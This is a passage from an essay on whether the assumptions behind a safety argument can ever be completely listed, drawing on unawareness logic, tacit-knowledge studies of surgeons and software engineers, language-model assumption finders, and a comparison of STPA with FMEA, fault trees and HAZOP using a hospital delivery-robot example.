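- *Plausibility*, $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K \neg K(E)$. Someone unaware of an event doesn't know that it has occurred, and doesn't know that they don't know.
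- *KU introspection*, $K U(E) = \emptyset$. Nobody knows, of a specific event, that they are unaware of it.
- *AU introspection*, $U(E) \subseteq U U(E)$. Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The proof is short. AU introspection and then plausibility, applied to the event $U(E)$, give

$$U(E) \subseteq U U(E) \subseteq \neg K \neg K U(E) = \neg K(\Omega).$$

The last step uses KU introspection, by which $K U(E)$ is empty, so $\neg K U(E)$ is the whole set $\Omega$. A person who is unaware of even one event therefore does not know $\Omega$, the event that occurs in every state.

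Models of knowledge usually assume *necessitation*, $K(\Omega) = \Omega$, which means that people always know what is true in every state. Under necessitation, nobody is ever unaware of anything. These models also usually assume *monotonicity*, which means that if $E$ implies $F$, then knowing $E$ implies knowing $F$. Under monotonicity, a person who is unaware of one event knows nothing. A further theorem replaces both assumptions with a milder condition, $\neg U(E) \subseteq K(\Omega)$, motivated by the idea that anyone aware of a statement knows an obvious truth about it, such as that it implies itself. Under this condition, a person unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

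These theorems are about "standard" models, which Dekel and colleagues define exactly. In a standard model, every state is a real possibility in which each statement is either true or false, and whether someone knows a statement depends only on the states in which it is true. They also give an example of a non-standard model with "subjective" states, where a statement the person is unaware of is neither true nor false. In that model, unawareness satisfies counterparts of all three axioms without becoming trivial.

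Later authors dispute even the result for standard models. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but note that it requires the axioms to hold in every state, including states included only to describe what the person considers possible. If the axioms hold only in the states the model is meant to describe, a standard model can contain real unawareness, and they construct one with three states. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation already fails for anyone with real unawareness, so it cannot count against the standard model.

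Fritz and Lederman then prove a new impossibility result for standard models, which requires its axioms to hold only in a single real state. The proof assumes that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of each part. They doubt that the assumption about "and" holds for every kind of awareness, because failing to attend to something differs from lacking the concepts to think of it.

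That distinction is useful for registers. The designers at Thule knew about the moon, and the robot's engineers know what a parcel is, so a good question could have helped either team list the missing assumption. Hempel mentions Röntgen's photographic plate, which blackened in a closed desk drawer and led physicists to recognise a new kind of radiation. Before that discovery, no question would have led anyone to list X-rays as a possible disturbance.

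None of the theorems shows that a given register is incomplete. They do mean that an analyst studying the engineers' blind spot must be careful about using the same set of states for the engineers' picture of the corridor and the analyst's own. KU introspection also implies that people keeping a register cannot list the specific factors they have overlooked, because they stop overlooking a factor when they write it down.

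People can still know that they have overlooked something. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist, knowing that the oncologist is aware of something that could help, without knowing what it is. Their logic uses a quantifier to express this as knowing that there is a statement one is unaware of.

Under the standard assumptions about knowledge and awareness, however, nobody in that logic can be uncertain whether they are aware of everything. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, allow this uncertainty by giving each possible world its own vocabulary. For the robot, one world might contain only the five quantities, while another also contains the length of the load. The engineers are aware of the same five in both worlds and cannot tell which world they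 are in. This seems to describe an honest team that has just finished its register correctly. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, extend the usual kind of model to several people, which would be needed to include the cleaner as well as the engineers.

### The dilemma of the catch-all assumption

A team that suspects its list of assumptions is incomplete can add the assumption that "nothing else interferes". This would close every gap, but nobody can inspect it. An inspector can check specific assumptions, such as one about wet floors, but they leave gaps.

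Hempel shows that better wording doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose an astronomer predicts the motion of two stars from the gravitational pull between them. The prediction assumes that no electric, magnetic or frictional force acts on them, and no "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic" influence either. Newton's second law refers to the *total* force on a body, so the theory can state this assumption in one sentence, that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. That sentence is precise and excludes every other force, including those nobody has thought of. But to apply it, the astronomer needs another proviso, that any calculation of the total force has included every relevant influence.

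People can discover that a proviso was false. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers suspected an unknown planet and found Neptune. In other cases, the question stays open. Robert Millikan measured electric charge on oil drops and found that it came in multiples of a smallest unit, while Felix Ehrenhaft reported smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust, evaporation or a run-down battery could explain them. Ehrenhaft tried carefully to exclude such disturbances and still got his results, which others generally could not reproduce and nobody ever fully explained.

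Hempel adds that physicists cannot blame an unspecified disturbance every time a prediction fails, because the theory would then predict nothing. Similarly, if a safety team's register of assumptions includes "nothing else interferes", the team can attribute any unexpected collision to a violation of that assumption, and no accident would ever count against the safety argument.

There are intermediate options, though, and the robot's register can illustrate them.

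| Line in the register | What it covers | How to check it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry | Water | Look at the floor | Oil, wax, dust |
| Friction is at least 0.15 at every point of the floor | Anything that makes the floor slippery | Measure at sample points | A slope, a weak brake |
| The robot slows by at least 1.43 m/s² whenever it brakes | Anything that weakens braking | Measure during braking | A long parcel, a walking person |
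| Nothing else interferes | Everything | No specific check | Nothing |

The assumption about slowing is more useful than either extreme. It specifies an effect without listing the causes, so it covers spilt oil, worn tyres and causes nobody has imagined, and engineers can still measure it. This works because anything that weakens the robot's braking changes one number, the rate at which it slows. The length of a parcel doesn't affect that number, so the assumption doesn't cover it. A measurement on Monday is evidence about Tuesday only if the floor and the brakes stay much the same.

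### Computing the weakest assumption

The strongest counterexample to the claim that assumptions cannot be listed comes from verification. Once engineers have fixed the vocabulary, a computer can sometimes find the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, meaning the one that excludes every dangerous case and no safe one. In preliminary work, Seshia and colleagues extracted assumptions that a system can monitor as it runs, but only in simple cases.

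For the robot, keep the speed at 2 m/s, the reaction time at 0.3 s and the detection distance at 2.0 m, and ask what the corridor must be like. The unknowns are the braking $a$ and the speed $w$ at which a person approaches. The stopping condition becomes

$$0.6 + \frac{2}{a} + w\left(0.3 + \frac{2}{a}\right) < 2.0,$$

and solving it for $a$ gives

$$a > \frac{2(1+w)}{1.4 - 0.3w}$$

for any $w$ below about 4.7 m/s. Above that speed no brakes are good enough. A motionless person requires braking of 1.43 m/s², somebody approaching at 0.5 m/s requires 2.4 m/s², and somebody approaching at 1 m/s requires about 3.6 m/s². The condition involves only adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers, so an algebra program can derive it by a standard procedure called quantifier elimination.

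This single line is complete for the vocabulary. It covers infinitely many combinations of floor and pedestrian, including ones nobody on the team has considered. The claim that assumptions cannot all be listed is therefore false within this vocabulary.

The weakest assumption isn't always the most useful, because the robot can't measure its braking until it brakes. Seshia and colleagues accept that designers may have to settle for a stronger assumption that the system can monitor efficiently and a human operator can understand. For example, the robot might drive only if its last brake test reached 3 m/s² and nobody ahead is approaching faster than 0.7 m/s. These conditions are enough for a safe stop if the floor ahead is like the test floor, but they sometimes keep the robot parked when it could have driven safely.

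The result still depends on the model the engineers gave the program. In their first model the person's position was a fixed number, so there was no $w$. The same procedure would have returned $a > 1.43$ as the weakest assumption, which is correct for that model but doesn't show that the person's movement matters. The output also leaves out the length $L$ by which a load sticks out, unless the engineers include it in the model. If they do, the denominator becomes $1.4 - L - 0.3w$, and a 0.5 m parcel requires braking of about 2.2 m/s² even for a motionless person, which is more than the robot can achieve.

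How much this matters depends on the setting. Smith expects models to do best where people have already clearly defined the relevant objects and relationships, as in warehouse inventories or the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. He calls these settings "systematic domains", a term from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In a hospital corridor, by contrast, somebody has to tell the engineers that loads stick out, and the porter who straps the parcels on probably knows this.

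## Tacit knowledge and what specialists leave unstated

If an engineer asked the porter whether parcels stick out past the robot's sensor, he would probably say yes. He may not have mentioned it because nobody asked, or because it seemed too obvious. Other knowledge is harder to collect because the person who has it can't put it into words, however good the questions are. People call both kinds tacit, but they support different conclusions about assumption registers. Finding a missing assumption that somebody could have stated is possible, though it takes time and good questions. An argument that some assumptions are impossible to list has to rest on knowledge that nobody can state.

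### Skills that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. They can pick a familiar face out of a crowd, for example, without being able to explain how. In an earlier book he used cycling as an example. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards that side, and at half the speed, the same lean requires a turn four times as sharp. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

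But Polanyi could state the rule, so someone studying a skill from outside can sometimes describe what the person who has it can't. A register also rarely has to explain how the skill works. If a safety argument depends on a cyclist keeping her balance, the engineers can write "the rider can cycle" and check it with a riding test.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unstated:

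- *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because they want to keep it secret, think it obvious or don't realise what the listener needs to hear.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, as balancing on a bicycle does. The cyclist can't describe it, but scientists may be able to, and engineers can build machines that balance.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge comes only from living among other people. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which depends on what drivers and cyclists in a particular place expect of each other. He sees no way to write it all down or build it into a machine.

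Driverless taxis now carry passengers in city traffic, so Collins's 2010 claim about machines looks weaker than it did. His claim about writing the knowledge down has held up better, since those cars learned much of their driving from data and their developers probably couldn't write that knowledge out as a list of rules.

Only somatic and collective knowledge could support a claim of impossibility, and even then the claim may not apply to a register. Hospital staff know when to step aside for a trolley and when to expect it to wait, but might struggle to explain how they know. The robot's safety argument needs a limit on how fast people walk towards the robot, which engineers can measure, but not a full account of these manners. The engineers still have to realise that the manners matter, and they might not notice if staff got used to the robot and stopped stepping aside.

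When asked directly what they know, experts may only name a skill. For *Demystifying Tacit Knowledge in Graphic Design* (2024), researchers explained tacit knowledge to ten designers with at least five years' experience and asked for examples from their work. One answered, "A sense of judging strange balance, symmetry, ratio, or color of elements". An engineer could learn from this answer whom to consult, but not what the designer looks for.

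### Searle's background

The philosopher John Searle's argument would apply even to people who can express everything they know. In *Literal Meaning* (1978), he considers the sentence "the cat is on the mat", which we read taking gravity for granted. If the cat and the mat were floating in outer space and just touching, it would be unclear whether the sentence was true. We could add "in a gravitational field", but then somebody could describe a cat that hangs from wires and barely touches the mat. Each addition also has a clear meaning only if we take other things for granted. Searle concludes that these background assumptions have no fixed number and that any attempt to state them brings in others. In *Intentionality* (1983), he goes further and treats the background as mostly a set of abilities rather than statements that could be listed.

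Line 4 of the robot's register states that the sensor detects "any person ahead" at 2.0 m or more. This can be questioned in the same way, because it is unclear whether "any person ahead" includes somebody behind a glass door or a person in a mirror. Whatever the engineers add, a determined reader can find another odd case that the wording doesn't settle.

One reply is that a safety argument has to support a single decision, such as whether this robot may run in this corridor. The engineers have to settle what "person" means only for situations that could arise in the corridor and would change the decision. They can often do this with a test procedure that different inspectors carry out in the same way. Following the procedure also takes background knowledge, as Searle would point out, but the inspectors share enough of it to get the same result without writing it down.

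I think the reply mostly succeeds, but it fails where the people who write a line and the people who rely on it take different things for granted. The engineers may have tested the sensor on standing adults, while a nurse would expect "any person ahead" to include a patient who has collapsed on the floor. Somebody could be injured because of this unstated difference, though a single question from the nurse would reveal it. Someone still has to judge which readings matter, and Searle's argument gives no reason to think this is impossible for one corridor.

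### What surgeons leave out when they explain a procedure

Some of the clearest counts of what experts leave out come from surgery, where experienced people have to explain a task in full to beginners. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An investigator then reviewed the films and asked each surgeon probing questions, a method called cognitive task analysis. The team used the interviews to build a checklist of 26 steps and another of decision points, then scored what each surgeon had said while teaching against both.

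| | Steps where the surgeon said what to do | Steps where the surgeon said how to do it | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three surgeons had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to practice, which makes a skill automatic, and write that experts have "literally lost access" to some of what they do. That seems too strong, since the checklists came from interviews with the same three surgeons, and at least one of them had put each missing item into words.

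The percentages probably overstate how much a learner would have missed. The checklists include obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a teacher might think too obvious to mention. They also include choosing the type of wire loop for removing a growth, which may not have come up with every patient. Each surgeon appeared in only one film, a single analyst did the interviews, and Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might have produced different lists.

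*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a stricter test, which compared three experts' teaching with a "gold standard" list of 46 items drawn up with three other surgeons. The experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck, and omitted on average 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, they described 20 of the 46 items when simply asked to recall the procedure, and 31 once the interviewer used probing questions. Even then, they left out 15 items that the other surgeons had thought necessary.

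*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports another comparison, this one involving vascular surgeons. Surgeons who described an operation unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. A structured interview with one surgeon produced a more complete and accurate description than several surgeons gave unaided. Surgeons who made heavy use of visual aids and instruments to act out the operation also remembered more of it. By analogy, the robot's engineers might learn more by walking the corridor with the cleaner than by asking her for a list in an office.

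The interviews take a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analyzing one procedure, and they cite an estimate that trained analysts need 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise.

### What software engineers write down

Software teams meet the same difficulty when they ask future users what a system must do. *What Stakeholders Will or Won't Say* notes that people raise some topics in interviews unprompted and others only when asked. It proposes a diagram showing how likely people are to raise each topic, so that interviewers know what to ask about. Interviews at 12 companies for *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021) revealed tacit knowledge as a problem that none of the earlier studies in its comparison had identified.

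When requirements have gaps, engineers fill them with assumptions. In *Incomplete Software Requirements and Assumptions Made by Software Engineers*, Albayrak, Kurtoğlu and Bıçakçı asked 251 software engineers from eight companies to turn incomplete requirements into a design or a program. Whether the engineers answered in source code, pseudo code (an informal outline of a program) or a prototype significantly affected how many assumptions they made explicit. So the number of assumptions on paper depends partly on the form of the answer, as well as on what the engineers know. Explicit assumptions are preferable because somebody can check them, according to a related study of 92 engineers on 16 projects, *Are software engineers' responses to incomplete requirements related to project characteristics?* (2009). Both studies count the assumptions that engineers stated, which doesn't show how many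 others they made silently.

The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to make recording assumptions routine with a prototype described in *Assumptions Management in Software Development* (Lewis, Mahatham and Wrage, 2004). Developers wrote each assumption as a labelled comment in their Java code, a program collected the comments in a database, and someone with the right knowledge marked each one valid or invalid. The team used the method while building the prototype, so the paper's examples show what programmers write down when they are required to record assumptions.

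Lewis and colleagues sort the assumptions into five types:

- *Control*, such as that one part of the program has already run before another starts.
- *Environment*, such as that the database is a particular version of Oracle, or that the output will appear in a fixed-width font.
- *Data*, such as that no line contains a million characters or more.
- *Usage*, such as that somebody will start the program from the command line with two parameters.
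- *Convention*, such as that the comments follow a particular version of a standard.

Writing assumptions down exposed mistakes. One developer assumed that the combination of an assumption's type and text would always be unique, so the program could use it as an identifier. The reviewers rejected this because programmers copy and paste code, comments included. Lewis and colleagues report that most of the rejected assumptions were developers' readings of the requirements, made when nobody was available to answer a question, but they don't give the numbers.

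The developers found the extra work small and liked the early feedback. But developers can comment only on assumptions they notice they are making. Nobody on the robot's team decided that people in the corridor stand still, so nobody would have written a comment about it. Lewis and colleagues wanted to extend the method to requirements and design, where it could catch conflicts earlier. The SEI group dropped the topic, citing how much organisations differ in how they do requirements and design.

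### Language models that look for unstated assumptions

A language model could help list unstated assumptions, because it doesn't leave things out for seeming obvious and its training text describes far more corridors than any engineer has visited. Harel, Aßmann and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, tried this with GPT-4 in what they call "rudimentary experiments". They asked it for the equations of a pendulum's motion and then for the assumptions behind them. It listed thirteen, including a small angle of swing, no friction and a rigid rod. It left out that the pivot stays fixed in space and that the pendulum swings in a single plane. When they asked about these two separately, it answered correctly and confirmed that both belonged on the list.

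Harel and colleagues turned the misses into two standard questions to ask about any system: which of its points stay fixed in space, and how many dimensions does the model allow for? The first would have been very useful to the robot's engineers, since their model fixed the position of the person. Harel and colleagues make a similar point about constants in a program, where reviewers tend to check whether the value is right and can easily overlook the assumption that it never changes.

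In another experiment they described a vehicle with a few states, such as moving or standing, and asked GPT-4 for distinctions that the description had missed. Its ten suggestions included wet and icy roads and whether the vehicle was loaded, which resemble the wet floor and the parcel. But GPT-4 mentioned the load because of its effect on fuel consumption, performance and wear, so an engineer would still have had to think of a load that sticks out in front. They ran only single trials and did not count false alarms, and the model is now several generations old.

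Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, report figures for a complete system. They define a hidden assumption exactly. For a requirement $R$, let $W(R)$ be everything that a competent software architect would need to assume in order to implement $R$ correctly, and let $E(R)$ be the part that $R$ states. The hidden assumptions are what remains:

$$A(R) = W(R) \setminus E(R)$$

They note that nothing in the wording of a requirement marks such a gap, yet their system starts from the wording. A small language model picks out words whose meaning seems unclear, such as "quickly", and a larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, proposes the assumption behind each one. For "Doctors can update patient records quickly", it proposed that 95% of updates finish in under 500 milliseconds. That may be a sensible target, but nothing suggests that any doctor had it in mind, so the system seems to have made a new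 decision rather than found an unstated assumption.

On requirements held back for testing, the system found 78% of the assumptions on the reference list, and 19% of the assumptions it proposed matched nothing on the list. The same model with a simple prompt and no preselected words found 61%, and 37% of its proposals matched nothing on the list.

The weak point is the reference list, which contains 847 assumptions for 312 requirements. Singh and colleagues call the labelling manual and report good agreement between annotators, but they describe a script that sent each requirement to a language model and saved the assumptions it returned. If the list was made this way, the 78% largely measures how well one language model agrees with another. The script also skipped any requirement for which the model returned no assumptions, so the test can't measure how often the system raises a false alarm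 about a requirement with nothing missing. And a program matched assumptions by comparing their wording, so the same assumption in different words could count as a miss.

Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of twelve interviews, each about an hour long, at the cybersecurity company eSentire, along with a description of the company's software tools. They asked it to suggest software that the speakers' remarks pointed to but that nobody had requested. Two experts from the company, neither of them an author, each spent four to five hours reviewing its 104 suggestions. On average, they thought that 75% would save time and 14.5% would save no time or take extra time. The two experts agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

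The model also extracted all the requirements that people had stated outright, but 27% of what it extracted was wrong, judged against a list that the first author compiled and experts at the company checked. There is no recall figure for the unstated requirements because nobody had a list of them. They were ideas for automation, and missing one does little harm. A safety team would have the same difficulty measuring recall, and an assumption it missed could hurt someone.

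### Scoring against a list that someone could write

Each recall figure or omission rate in these studies is measured against a reference list, which contains only items that a person or a program has stated. The surgical studies are therefore good evidence that asking specialists once leaves a lot out, and that better questions recover part of it. They can't show that some knowledge is impossible to state, because such knowledge would never be on the list.

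Suppose all six surgeons in the cricothyrotomy study make the same small hand adjustment and none of them mentions it. The gold standard would leave it out too, and a surgeon who described all 46 items would score 100%. If a seventh surgeon then mentioned the adjustment, the list would grow to 47 items and the same description would score only 98%.

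## STPA and other hazard analyses compared

The surgeons revealed more when asked probing questions than when simply asked to describe the operation. Hazard analysis applies the same idea to machines. Engineers work through a fixed set of questions, so their list depends less on what happens to come to mind.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a fairly recent hazard analysis method. Nancy Leveson, who doubts that complete models of complex physical systems exist, developed it because older methods concentrate on parts that break. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, sensors in them produced a false signal, which the software treated as a landing, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Such signals were normal for those sensors, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements,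 so the lander crashed although no part had failed.

### The delivery robot in four steps

Engineers using STPA start with the losses they want to prevent. For the robot, these might be an injury to someone in the corridor and a parcel that never arrives. Then they list hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings, and the engineers might write down two:

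- H1: The robot is too close to a person to stop before reaching them.
- H2: The robot is standing still and blocking the corridor when people need to get past.

A wet floor doesn't belong on this list because it is a state of the surroundings, and a worn brake doesn't belong because it is a cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards that describe the whole system, partly because reviewers find it harder to see what is missing from a longer list. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, so H1 becomes "the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person".

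The engineers also have to decide where the system ends, since a system is "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". If they count the parcel as part of the robot, "reaching" a person includes reaching them with the front of the parcel, which may prompt somebody to ask how long parcels are. That question may not come up if they treat the parcel as cargo.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The hospital's delivery desk sends destinations to the robot's program, and the program sends commands to the motor and brakes. Arrows for these instructions point down, while feedback arrows point up, carrying the sensor's reports of people ahead and the wheel speed. Each controller has a process model, which is what it takes to be true when it chooses a command. The program's process model includes a person who stays 2.0 m ahead.

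Third, the engineers take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, and for "brake" the answers might look like this:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example for the robot | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The program doesn't brake when a person is 2.0 m ahead | H1 |
| Given when it does harm | The program brakes sharply while a porter is pushing a bed close behind | None listed |
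| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The program brakes more than 0.5 s after the sensor detects a motionless person | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The program releases the brakes halfway through the stop, or keeps them on during an evacuation | H1 or H2 |

The 0.5 s is the time the robot takes to cover the 1.0 m of detection distance that it doesn't need for braking. If the program releases the brakes halfway through the one-second stop, the robot is still moving at 1 m/s with 0.65 m to go. Braking too weakly belongs in the "given when it does harm" row because the program does give the command, but with the wrong strength.

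The bed matches neither hazard. Leveson and Thomas say that an unsafe command without a matching hazard may mean that a hazard is missing, so the engineers should add one, such as "the robot slows faster than people behind it can". The five-line register covered only people in front of the robot, so the table has already exposed a gap in it.

In the fourth step, the engineers ask why the program might give an unsafe command and why a correct command might not have its intended effect. The program might fail to brake because dirt covers the sensor, or brake too late because its process model has the person standing still. It might also brake correctly while the wheels slide on a wet floor. Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem with an aircraft landing on a wet runway.

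### Which parts an engineer can finish

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe command "provably complete", presumably because they cover every case. Either the program gives a command or it doesn't. If it does, the command can be wrong for the situation, including in its strength or direction, or it can start at the wrong moment or last for the wrong length of time.

A reviewer can therefore check that the engineers have considered every combination. If the program has four commands, say brake, set speed, steer and sound the horn, the table has 16 cells, and an empty one is easy to see. But a filled cell may still be incomplete. Under "Given when it does harm", the engineers can list any number of situations, such as the bed or a tall load that tips over when the robot brakes on a ramp. Although the categories are exhaustive, which situations the engineers list in each depends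 on what they know about the corridor.

The control structure depends even more on the analysts. Suppose they include the porter, with an arrow to the robot labelled "load parcel". When they ask how this command could do harm, somebody will probably suggest a parcel that is too heavy or too long. If they leave the porter out, the table has no row for loading, and a reviewer will still find every cell filled. The diagram is unlikely to help, because whether a parcel sticks out is a matter of geometry. Leveson and Thomas say that control structures don't typically capture purely physical or geometric relationships, such as the distance between two parts or the spread of a fire.

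Engineers can find some mistakes in the diagram later. If they mislabel a command as feedback, the search for causes will still turn up the same problem, and it can also reveal feedback that a controller needs and doesn't get. It is less likely to reveal a person or machine that nobody had linked to the system. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled all the cars while they were on a ferry, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas use the case to show that trouble can arise without a failed part. But to catch it with STPA, the device's designers would have had to include ferries in their analysis.

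Lists of causes have no natural end either. In the handbook's example of an aircraft whose brake controller does not detect touchdown, the list includes a wet runway, delayed wheel-speed signals, conflicting signals in a crosswind, failed speed sensors and failed ground switches, and it ends with "Etc." One of the handbook's other prompts is "unanticipated conditions in the process environment", which reminds engineers to keep thinking but has the same weakness as "nothing else interferes".

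This makes some of the handbook's claims hard to accept as written. Leveson writes that STPA covers software and human operators, "ensuring that the hazard analysis includes all potential causal factors in losses". She also writes that engineers can use it early in development to identify "unknown unknowns" that they previously found only in operation. She says that STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, omits no causes. That is believable if it means that the theory excludes no *kind* of cause. But a finished analysis can still leave out causes, as the "Etc." in the worked example shows.

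Thomas has since worked on the weaker step, the search for causes. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2023) asks whether engineers can make this search as rigorous as the table of commands. He suggests that they start with a few broad scenarios that reviewers can easily check for coverage, look for solutions at that level, and add detail only where they find none. His goals in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) include guiding newcomers who get stuck and providing a way to review whether the scenarios are complete.

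For collisions with a person ahead, three broad scenarios would do:

- The program doesn't brake in time.
- The program brakes, but the robot doesn't slow as it should.
- The robot slows exactly as it should and hits the person anyway.

These cover every such collision, including ones with causes nobody has imagined. The register line about slowing by at least 1.43 m/s² deals with much of the second scenario. The long parcel and the walking person both belong to the third scenario, where somebody still has to think of parcels.

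### FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP

Older methods start from different lists. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes the three common older methods.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts. Engineers list how each part can fail and what would follow. For the robot, they would list a worn brake pad and a dead sensor. They usually also score each failure. Sulaman and colleagues multiply scores from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, so a failure can score up to 125. FMEA is limited because it considers one cause at a time.

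A fault tree begins with the accident. Engineers write "the robot hits a person" at the top, ask how it could happen, and connect the causes with AND and OR gates until they reach events they don't want to break down further. They can then work out every minimal combination of these events that leads to the accident. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile.

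In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a leader takes a team of five or six people through the design and asks how the system could deviate from it. The leader usually prompts them with guide words such as "more", "less" and "late". For example, the prompt "less detection distance" might make somebody think of dust on the lens.

| Method | What people write down first | What they can then check exhaustively | How the long parcel gets onto the list |
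|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Who controls what | Every command against four categories | Somebody includes the porter |
| FMEA | The parts and how each can fail | Every listed failure | Somebody counts the load as a part |
| Fault tree | The accident and its causes | Every combination of listed causes | Somebody adds a load that sticks out as a cause |
| HAZOP | The intended values in the design | Every value against every guide word | The design gives a length for the load |

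The exhaustive part of each method works on a list that people made beforehand. The methods still differ in practice, because a diagram of who controls what might remind engineers of the porter, but a parts list probably wouldn't.

### Studies that compare the methods

Leveson reports that in many comparisons, analysts using STPA found all the scenarios that users of the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing had failed. They also needed much less time. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only those using STPA found its cause.

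That last design is strong because nobody can fit the list to an answer they don't know. But the handbook gives no counts and refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops. Leveson also has an interest in the outcome because she invented the method.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. Across the three groups, students applied every method once to every system. They had two hours of training in a method and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

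| Mean over three sessions | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements reported ("recall") | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The differences in recall were statistically significant. STPA took the longest, contrary to Leveson's claim about time, though the participants were beginners. It filled almost the whole two-hour session, so the groups might have found more requirements with more time. Per hour of work, STPA produced about 23% of the requirements, FMEA 21% and fault trees 16%, so much of STPA's lead over FMEA came from the extra time.

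The recall figures are less informative than the term "recall" implies. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divide the number of requirements from one method by the total from all three. If two groups had found the same requirement and the total counted it once, the three shares would add up to more than 100%, but they add up to exactly 100%. Either no two groups found the same requirement, which is hard to believe for something as simple as a train door, or the total counted each repeat separately. The 44% is therefore only the STPA groups' share of all the requirements written down. It doesn't measure how many requirements they missed or whether they found the same ones as the other groups.

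The comparison may also have favoured STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner predicted that STPA would beat FMEA and that FMEA would beat fault trees. Abdulkhaleq's doctoral thesis was about an STPA-based approach to safety engineering, with software to support it. The two researchers took their types of requirement partly from a classification by Leveson, which probably suits her method, STPA. However, the students didn't know the hypotheses. There were only nine group reports, three per method, so one unusually good group could have changed the results a lot.

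Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system much like the robot, a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes by itself. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22, with 13 in common, for a total of 30 different hazards. The researchers conclude that the methods deliver similar results. Sulaman had carried out the STPA for an earlier study, but this conclusion doesn't favour either method.

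On these counts, FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed, and STPA found nine that FMEA missed. That contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods do. From the STPA results, Sulaman and colleagues suggested that the method helps analysts with limited experience find the "complete set of catastrophic hazards". But they rated 15 of the 21 FMEA hazards catastrophic or critical and the other six moderate, so at least two of the eight that STPA missed were catastrophic or critical.

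The counts are approximate, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, and someone who divided the hazards differently would get different totals. And with only one analysis per method, the lists may differ as much because of the people as because of the methods.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, has compared all four methods for digital control systems in nuclear plants. It concluded that no single method was enough, and its current procedure combines STPA with fault trees. In *Risk Informed Design*, a set of slides for EPRI, Gibson (2022) calls STPA "efficient and proven" and refers to EPRI workshops and experiments. EPRI didn't invent STPA, so its approval is stronger evidence than the inventors' own, though by 2022 it had a stake in the method because it had built a procedure on it. Its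 decision to keep fault trees is consistent with the car study, in which each method caught things that the other missed.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

Comparing two hazard lists for the same system can also give an estimate of how many hazards are on neither list. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards for the robot, another team working separately lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 distinct hazards.

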